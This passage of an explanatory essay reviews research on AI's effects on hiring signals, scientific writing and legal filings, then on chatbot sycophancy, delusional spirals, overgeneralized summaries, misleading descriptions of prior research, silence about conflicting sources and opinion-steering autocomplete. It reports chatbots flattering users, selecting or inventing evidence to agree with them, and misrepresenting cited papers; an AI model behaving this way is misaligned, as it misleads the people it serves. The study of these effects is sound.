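One weakness of this evidence is that ratings exist only for workers who got the job, and the later sample has 1,659 of them, against 8,185 in the earlier one. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain why the later estimate is lower, because even the top of its 95% confidence range is less than half the earlier estimate. A bigger weakness is that applications per job also doubled and coders could by then use AI for the work itself, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change in hiring was due to the proposals.

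To isolate that effect, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers make choices. Each worker knows her own ability and what the job would cost her, and she chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. Employers then infer her ability from what they see. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market as if proposals took no effort to write and gave employers no information.

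In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, and employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs. Nobody has observed these changes in who gets hired. Ability here is estimated from workers' prices and effort, not measured by a test.

Although employers are the ones who know less, workers bear most of the harm in the simulation. Able workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily compete on price. Employers lose almost nothing, since they pay less for the worse work they get.

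The simulation is an extreme case. Real employers still put some value on tailored proposals in 2024, and they could look for other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also studied Freelancer in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They found that employers gave more weight to past work on the platform once AI-assisted letters became common, and found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed over six months.

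That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Galdin and Silbert's simulation also predicts only small changes in those totals. Most of the harm in the simulation comes from the wrong people getting the jobs, which the totals can't show. Past work may also be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, and newcomers have no past work to point to. *Signaling in the Age of AI* itself warns that the loss could be worse in labour markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives.

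Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found similar evidence in contracts on Upwork, a rival platform, around the release of ChatGPT. In the job categories most exposed to AI, the skills and experience in workers' profiles became less important for predicting whom employers wanted, and price became more important. One would expect this if profiles had become less believable, but employers may also care less about a worker's skill when AI can do more of the job.

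Recruiters don't seem easily impressed by AI-written letters. *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics*, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get those applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more, though they can act on that preference only if they can identify those letters.

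### Complex prose in scientific papers

Editors and reviewers have also used writing as a rough guide to quality. If a paper explains a difficult result precisely, its authors have probably spent a long time thinking about it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether writing is still a sign of effort or competence, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions of the same abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They classed a later abstract as probably AI-assisted if its wording was more like the rewritten versions, and counted its author as an AI user from then on.

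On arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), authors who began using AI then posted 36% more papers than similar authors who had not. The difference was 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law).

Kusumegi and colleagues then examined whether papers with more complex writing, based on sentence and word length, were more likely to have been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

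Information is lost because readers usually don't know which papers were AI-assisted. A reader who knew could count complex prose against those papers and in favour of the others. When she reads a mixture without knowing which are which, the two patterns partly cancel out, and she can learn little about any one paper from its complex prose.

As Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, their study doesn't establish that AI caused any of this. Productive authors may have been quicker to adopt it. The method also almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the papers it catches may come disproportionately from careless users, whose work would be weaker anyway. Long words also don't make writing good. I expect the reversal is real for unedited text from 2023 and 2024 models, but it is weaker evidence about careful use or newer models.

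### Documents that look official

Courts and governments rely on a similar inference. A judge who receives a brief in the proper form assumes that a lawyer has read the cases it cites. Daniel Atherton, who writes the AI Incident Database's quarterly reviews, argues that AI undermines this assumption. Readers trust familiar types of document, such as court filings, journal articles and white papers, partly because they have normally undergone a certain kind of scrutiny. Atherton (2025) writes in *AI Incident Roundup* that language models can reproduce these forms "without inheriting the procedures that are supposed to give them force".

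The incidents he lists are mostly of a different kind. They include a filing in an Australian murder case with fictitious citations and a Deloitte report to the Australian government with an allegedly fabricated legal quotation. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July has 19 entries under failures of credibility in legal, policy, press and other formal records, and many of these also involve invented citations or quotations. An invented case citation is false, which anyone can confirm by looking it up, and a court can punish the lawyer who filed it. Judges have begun punishing such lawyers more firmly, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

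Atherton's argument applies just as well to a brief in which every citation is real but no lawyer has read the cases. Nobody would report such a brief as an incident. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can't have read it, so invented citations reveal some of the filings that nobody checked. If models stop inventing cases, lawyers may keep filing unchecked briefs without leaving this clue.

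This is an interpretation of the incidents, not a measurement. Testing it would require comparing how often lawyers read the cases they cite now with how often they did before chatbots existed. Even then, some surely copied citations from older briefs without reading the cases.

### Were the old signals fair?

These signals penalised capable people who wrote badly or in a second language, which is one reason not to regret losing them. Kusumegi and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, AI use was associated with a rise in output of 43% to 89%, depending on the preprint server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, and more papers don't necessarily mean fairer reviews, but the pattern fits the idea that English had been holding some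 scientists back.

Galdin and Silbert scored proposals on Freelancer.com for tailoring separately from general qualities such as correct grammar, professional tone and relevant experience. Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay for tailoring, but the study detected no such willingness for the general qualities. The signal therefore appears to have depended more on tailoring than on good English, though a worker writing in a second language may still have needed longer to tailor a proposal.

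A change can also make a signal fairer and less informative at the same time. Suppose 80% of strong native speakers write a good letter, compared with 40% of strong applicants writing in a second language and 20% of weak applicants in either group. An employer who interviews only people with good letters misses 20% of the strong native speakers and 60% of the other strong applicants. If chatbots raise every rate to 95%, she misses 5% of the strong applicants in each group. This removes the unfairness, but she now interviews 95% of the weak applicants, up from 20%.

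An employer who can't rely on written applications or interview every applicant will have to choose in some other way, which may be no fairer. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions. On Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued applicants from South Asia about $49 less than otherwise similar applicants from English-speaking countries, though they can't say how much of this was prejudice. A good proposal could help an applicant overcome that disadvantage. However, when they simulated hiring without proposals, hiring shifted much less between visible groups such as these than between more and less able workers, so the evidence for this worry is weak so far.

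### A conference tries a replacement

Better tests could make up for the loss. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening methods that applicants can't game with AI, or short trial jobs that let employers see how someone works. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something similar for its 2027 meeting.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. The committee expects more submissions, more mediocre ones, and talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

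Feige (2026) notes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, is becoming more common. A reviewer can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but a correct proof is no longer good evidence that its author understood it.

The STOC rules limit each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, which reviewers previously did not see, post their papers publicly, and submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk themselves, but allow AI to help with the slides. A paper without a video by 16 November 2026 counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

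The video roughly meets Spence's condition. Someone who understands a proof can explain it with little preparation, while someone who doesn't has to learn it first or rehearse an AI-written script. Rehearsing a script isn't very hard, though, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A live examination would be more informative but would take reviewers far more time. Even 25-minute videos would total nearly 700 hours if every submission came with one.

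The cap on submissions, by contrast, is meant to keep the number of papers manageable. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, before the videos were due, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions, about double the earlier figure. That is a steeper rise than the 50% and 66% that the committee reports for two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS. The rules may still have deterred some people, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

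The new rules could also bring back some of the old unfairness. Naming authors makes it easier for reviewers to be swayed by reputation, although the committee does it so that authors will stand behind their work and conflicts of interest will be easier to avoid. People who are less fluent in English may find a half-hour talk harder than writing a paper they could polish with AI. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not announce which papers it has accepted until February 2027.

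## How true statements can mislead through selection and emphasis

Suppose ten true, independent facts bear on whether a new diet works, five for and five against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for the side it supports. A woman who starts out 50% sure the diet works and sees all ten stays at 50%, because the two sides cancel out. If a chatbot shows her only the five that favour the diet, and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds double five times to 32 to 1 and she ends up about 97% sure.

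She could do better if she knew how the chatbot chose its facts. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that the diet works, and each fact has a two-thirds chance of favouring the diet if it works and a one-third chance if it doesn't. If the chatbot picked five favourable facts out of ten, she learns only that at least five of the ten are favourable. The chance of that is 92% if the diet works and 21% if it doesn't, so she should now be about 81% sure that it works. If the chatbot had a hundred facts to pick from, it could almost certainly have found five favourable ones either way, so she should stay at 50%.

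| What she sees | How she thinks the chatbot chose | How sure she should be |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | It left nothing out | 50% |
| Five favourable facts | At random | 97% |
| Five favourable facts | The favourable ones out of ten | 81% |
| Five favourable facts | The favourable ones out of a hundred | 50% |

In the third row she reasons correctly and is still a long way from 50%, because she can't see the other five facts.

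A person who selects facts like this to mislead is paltering. A chatbot may do it without that aim, through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. Two papers from February 2026 work out how sycophancy would affect a user who reasons perfectly.

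### A chatbot that picks facts to please

In a delusional spiral, long conversations with a chatbot leave someone confident of an outlandish belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could happen to someone who makes no reasoning errors.

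Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities that match her current belief.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks at random. A sycophantic bot gives whichever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it.
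4. She updates by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the bot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of ten percentage points. At each setting they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Almost none did with an impartial bot, but half did with a bot that was always sycophantic, because it amplified whichever opinion the user happened to voice first. Even a bot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

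The researchers then barred the bot from saying anything false, so it could only choose which of two true items to report. Fewer users spiralled, but the rate still rose with sycophancy and was again significantly above the baseline at 10%.

Under the model's settings, only 40% of the evidence is misleading, but a bot with two items to choose from has at least one misleading item 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A user who says that vaccines are dangerous will therefore usually hear something true that supports her, which makes her more likely to say it again. Calculations from the same settings show that a truthful bot that always chose evidence to support the user would eventually bring about 15% of users to 99% confidence in the false belief, compared with under 1% for an impartial bot.

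Warning people about sycophancy may reduce the harm without eliminating it. Chandra and colleagues modelled a user who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports and estimates, as she goes along, how often it is being sycophantic. She spiralled much less often than a user without this knowledge, but bots that were sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled her significantly more often than an impartial bot did. Above 50%, she was misled less often because the flattery became easy to spot.

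With both remedies in place, the rate was still significantly above the baseline when the bot was sycophantic in at least 20% of rounds. The truthful bot misled informed users more often than the bot that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

The informed user's remaining risk must be small, however. If she is right about how the bot works and how common each level of sycophancy is, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about 1% of the time on average, because claims she holds with 99% confidence must be true about 99% of the time. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

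A warning may protect real users less than the simulated one. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet they kept spiralling. But a real user can ask a doctor about vaccines, while the simulated user learns about them only from the bot. The simulations show that selection alone can produce a spiral, but they can't show how often it does.

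In the chat logs of real spirals examined by *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), more than a third of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, for instance by telling him that his idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. Such open flattery goes well beyond selecting facts. Sycophancy also varies between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor GPT-4o and pushed back more.

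### Confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example of what one would expect to see if the hypothesis were true. She takes the example as independent evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths prove that such users get no closer to the truth on average, although each is likely to grow more confident.

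Suppose 100 users all think that theory A is 60% likely and theory B 40% likely, so 60 propose A to the chatbot and 40 propose B. Under A, an experiment gives a red result 80% of the time, and under B only 20%. The chatbot draws its example from whichever theory the user proposed, so 56 users see red (48 who proposed A and 8 who proposed B) and become 86% sure of A. The 44 who see another colour drop to 27%. Their average confidence in A stays at 60%, whichever theory is true. If A were true and the chatbot had reported real results, 80 users would have seen red and the average would have risen to 74%. If the sycophantic exchange continues long enough, about 60 users end up nearly certain of A and 40 nearly certain of B.

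Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got new sequences from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

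| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The sequences in the first three rows all obeyed the rule, so these participants saw nothing false. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" and then saw 8-10-12 learned very little from this true example. The ordinary chatbot in the last row did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. In the random group, the sharp drop in confidence was mostly justified, since seven in ten had not found the rule.

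The gap in discovery between the second and third rows could be due to chance. The differences in final ratings are also less secure, because 16% of the random group dropped out before that rating, against 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The puzzle was abstract, and participants had nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths add that the ordinary chatbot may have treated the task as a request to check the guess, or continued the pattern in the conversation, rather than flattered the user, but the user ends up overconfident in either case.

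Users' opinions can carry information, so a chatbot should not simply ignore them. A user who says her train was cancelled, for example, is probably a better source than the timetable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's view than her statement justifies as evidence, and treats separating this from useful updating as an unsolved problem.

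### Summaries that broaden a finding

Selection also happens within a sentence, when a summary keeps a finding but drops its conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the models had changed the past tense to the present, turned descriptions into recommendations, or turned results about particular patients into generics, which are statements about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective").

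Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 drew a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, though they suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. A model's "temperature" controls how random its wording is, and setting it to zero greatly reduced the problem.

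Human summarisers also exaggerate, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared chatbot summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the chatbots' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than this odds ratio may suggest. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, about 68% of the chatbots' would be. The experts were also writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated more.

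Scientists may introduce some of the overstatement in their abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, one model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. Chatbots that can't get past a paywall often have only the abstract.

### Where a broad statement becomes a false one

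Peters and Chin-Yee judged the broader claims against the original text and did not check whether they were true, though many may well be. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that one model often justified its reading of such statements by citing related findings or an established consensus, and these are sometimes good reasons.

A summary makes claims about both the world and its source, and either can be false without the other. One trial concluded that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The drug may be safe, but a summary that presents this as the trial's conclusion is false, because the conclusion does not mention safety.

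When a summary doesn't attribute a claim to a source, it is harder to tell whether the claim is false or only misleading. "Dulaglutide works in all young patients" is false if the drug fails in some of them, but "Dulaglutide works in young patients" can be true despite some exceptions, just as "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. Words that express confidence are just as imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. A broad summary can therefore leave readers with a badly exaggerated impression without containing a sentence that anyone could prove wrong.

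Newer models use both selection and emphasis in misleading ways when they describe earlier research. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers accepted at a 2026 conference and asked models whether anyone had studied them. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it plainly said that a question was unstudied only 8% of the time. Most of the other answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having largely answered it.

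The emphasis was misleading, but many of the supporting claims were also false. Of the models' 43 claims that a cited paper answered all of the question or all but one part of it, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

All six leading systems showed a gap between their judgements and what their answers plainly stated, and across 22 models the gap was larger in the more capable ones. A template that put the model's yes-or-no judgement before its checks of the cited papers raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Other AI models graded the answers, and Zyskind did not test whether the unclear answers lead real researchers to abandon good projects.

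### Silence about conflicting sources

An assistant can also report a document faithfully without mentioning that the document contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) started with exam questions on health, psychology and economics that five recent models reliably answered correctly. They had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer, then gave these documents to the five models.

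When the models had to choose an answer and justify it briefly, only about a third of their responses mentioned the conflict. For Gemini and two openly available models, the conflict came up considerably more often in the reasoning than in the answer, but chat services often hide the reasoning from users.

Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which users are least likely to catch on their own. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse.

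In these cases, the falsehood is in the user's document, and the model fails to mention that the document conflicts with its training data. Following the document is sometimes right, since it may be more recent than that data, but pointing out the disagreement would let the user decide. The models themselves rated the documents' plausibility, so human experts might find the "plausible" ones easier to spot than the ratings suggest.

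### Suggestions that steer a writer

Writing assistants can influence users' opinions by suggesting how to continue a sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favoring one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph supporting that side. They were also more likely to favor that side in a survey afterwards.

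*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Most participants did not notice the bias in the suggestions. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings made little difference.

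*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with AI moved from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. If this is right, the suggestions work like the five favourable facts about the diet. The writer may judge each one sensibly, but she thinks less about considerations the AI leaves out.

A change of opinion is not a harm in itself, since a suggestion may contain a good argument. But in the social media experiment, the researchers assigned each assistant a side, and people's opinions moved towards whichever side their assistant took, so they can't all have been moving towards the truth. Because the researchers chose the bias and measured opinions soon after the writing task, the experiments don't show how biased commercial assistants are or how long the effect lasts.

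### Misleading headlines and flagged falsehoods

None of these studies compares how much damage misleading selection and outright falsehood do across a population. A study of Facebook, not AI, makes that comparison. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated in early 2021.

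They reasoned that a link's impact depends on how persuasive it is and how many people see it. To measure persuasiveness, they showed survey participants headlines from 130 stories and asked them whether they intended to get vaccinated. They used crowd ratings and machine learning to extend the results to the other links, then combined these estimates with Facebook's figures on how many users had viewed each link.

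Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view but received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, says that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scroll past a headline never open the article.

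A true headline about a healthy doctor who died within two weeks of vaccination is very weak evidence against the vaccine. Suppose 100 million people get vaccinated and 1% of them would die within a year anyway. About 38,000 will then die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine is perfectly safe. Few of them will be healthy doctors, but a newspaper needs only one for its headline. At least one such death is therefore almost as likely with a safe vaccine as with a slightly dangerous one.

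The comparison has weaknesses. Participants reported their intentions, and the effects of most links are predictions. An unflagged link could also contain a falsehood that no fact-checker had caught, so the 46-fold difference isn't strictly a difference between true and false content. Even so, a difference this large makes it doubtful that fact-checkers were looking at most of the harm.

### When a chatbot's facts correct a false belief

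Chatbots can also use facts to bring people closer to the truth. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and the participants' belief fell substantially. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the test with 2,193 American adults to find out what made the chatbot effective.

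Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it, then rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The chatbot replied with counterevidence to the points they raised. In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while belief among people who chatted about an unrelated topic changed by 1.4 points.

Costello and colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

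| What the chatbot did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argued with evidence, as in 2024 | 10.9 points |
| Informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Kept its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Argued after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Tried to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message worked almost as well as a conversation. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less. The facts seem to have mattered more than the chatbot's manner or reputation.

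The effect has limits. The average participant still leaned towards the conspiracy theory afterwards, and only 17% to 23% of those who initially believed it ended up on the disbelieving side of the scale. These new experiments also measured belief immediately after the chat.

The results are good evidence against the idea that chatbots inevitably entrench false beliefs, but they don't contradict the two models of sycophancy. Those models concern a chatbot that selects evidence to support the user's beliefs, whereas this one selected evidence against them. Its selection was also one-sided, but that misleads people little when nearly all the evidence supports the same conclusion. If nine of the ten facts in the opening example had counted against the diet, seeing all ten would have lowered the woman's confidence in it to 0.4%, and seeing only those nine would have lowered it to 0.2%.

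A one-sided chatbot therefore does the most damage where the evidence is mixed, or where it argues for the wrong side. These experiments did not test a chatbot that chose true facts to support a conspiracy theory. Since people responded to evidence far more than to rapport, such a chatbot might be quite persuasive.

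## How relying on AI answers weakens checking and understanding

Even when a chatbot's answers are accurate and balanced, its users may get less practice at checking claims and may never learn why the answers are true.

### How checking falls away

Someone who wanted to know whether a medicine was safe with alcohol used to open several web pages. If two of them disagreed, she had a reason to doubt both and look further. A chatbot searches and compares sources for her and gives her one answer, so she may never see the disagreement. As its answers keep turning out to be right, she becomes more confident in the chatbot, checks less often and slowly gets worse at checking.

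Better answers could weaken checking, as Li and colleagues' accuracy paradox suggests. Suppose a user takes five minutes to check an answer and catches 80% of the mistakes. If a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 answers right, she would spend about eight hours checking them all and catch 16 mistakes, or about one every half-hour. If it gets 98 right, she would catch an average of 1.6 in the same time, or about one every five hours. Most people would stop checking at that point, and that might be the right choice for the questions in front of them.

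Now suppose that after a year without practice she catches only 40% of mistakes, and she turns to a subject where the chatbot is right only 80% of the time. Even if she checks all 100 answers, she now misses 12 mistakes instead of 4. These figures are invented, and whether people's ability to check declines like this is an empirical question.

A user who has received 98 right answers out of 100 from a chatbot has good reason to trust it, but that record gives her no reason to think she could have worked out the answers herself or would notice a wrong one.

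### The feeling of knowing

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which people accept text because it sounds plausible and feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it.

People may trust a chatbot's answers partly because of habits that usually serve them well. Fluent speakers are often competent, and confident ones often know what they are talking about. In a mock trial, jurors found confident witnesses more credible. In another experiment, people began to discount a witness's confidence only after learning from experience that it was misplaced. A chatbot can sound fluent and confident whether or not it is right, and a user who rarely checks its answers has little chance to learn when that confidence is misplaced.

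Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc also hold that language models cannot test a claim, so their answers are never more than plausible. This seems too strong. The models in Zyskind's experiment, for example, rejected most of their own mistaken claims once they checked the papers separately. But the point about users still holds, since a user can skip the work of judging an answer whether or not the model can test it.

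In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett make a related argument about scientists, warning of three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something deeply because an AI tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool has no point of view. The first illusion is closest to Epistemia. Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it with ordinary objects such as zips, which people think they understand until they have to explain how they work. Messeri and Crockett present these illusions as risks and do not measure how common they are among scientists who use AI.

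### Proofs that nobody needs to understand

AI systems can now write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then tests every step against fixed logical rules. Someone who has read the theorem and trusts the checker has better grounds for believing the theorem than most people have for most of their beliefs, but may have no idea why it is true.

This case doesn't fit the definition of Epistemia, because the proof has passed a strict evaluation, even though the user didn't carry it out. A person can therefore hold a very well-founded belief while understanding almost nothing about its basis.

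Humans still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. A mathematician who forgets this may get a valid proof of a statement she didn't intend. Noticing the mistake takes some understanding, though much less than following the proof would.

Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods and to see which assumptions matter. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

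If a theorem would otherwise have stayed unproved, mathematicians are better off with a proof they can't explain than with none. They lose something only if they would otherwise have found a proof they understood, or if they stop trying to understand the one they have. A mathematician who admits that she can't explain the proof also has no illusion that she understands it.

### Surveys and brain recordings

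*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

This fits the sequence above, but people may simply trust AI most on tasks that need little thought. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that people's reports of making less effort describe their experience and don't show that they have lost a skill. The same applies to the reports in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), where software engineers said they read documentation and used debugging tools less often with AI. They also said they were getting better at designing software and directing AI agents.

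For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity while 54 people wrote essays over three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tool. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without help and those who had used no tool got ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users did not fully catch up. Kosmyna and colleagues called the harm "cognitive debt".

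The study attracted a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence. In *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. They counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. They also reported opposite findings in different parts of the paper for one fourth-session result on quoting.

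Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connections could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. People also naturally feel less ownership of an essay that a chatbot partly wrote, and they may quote it badly for the same reason. The search-engine users quoted their essays about as well as those who had no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help builds up a debt.

### Trials that take the AI away

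Better evidence comes from experiments that assign people at random to work with or without AI and then test everyone without it.

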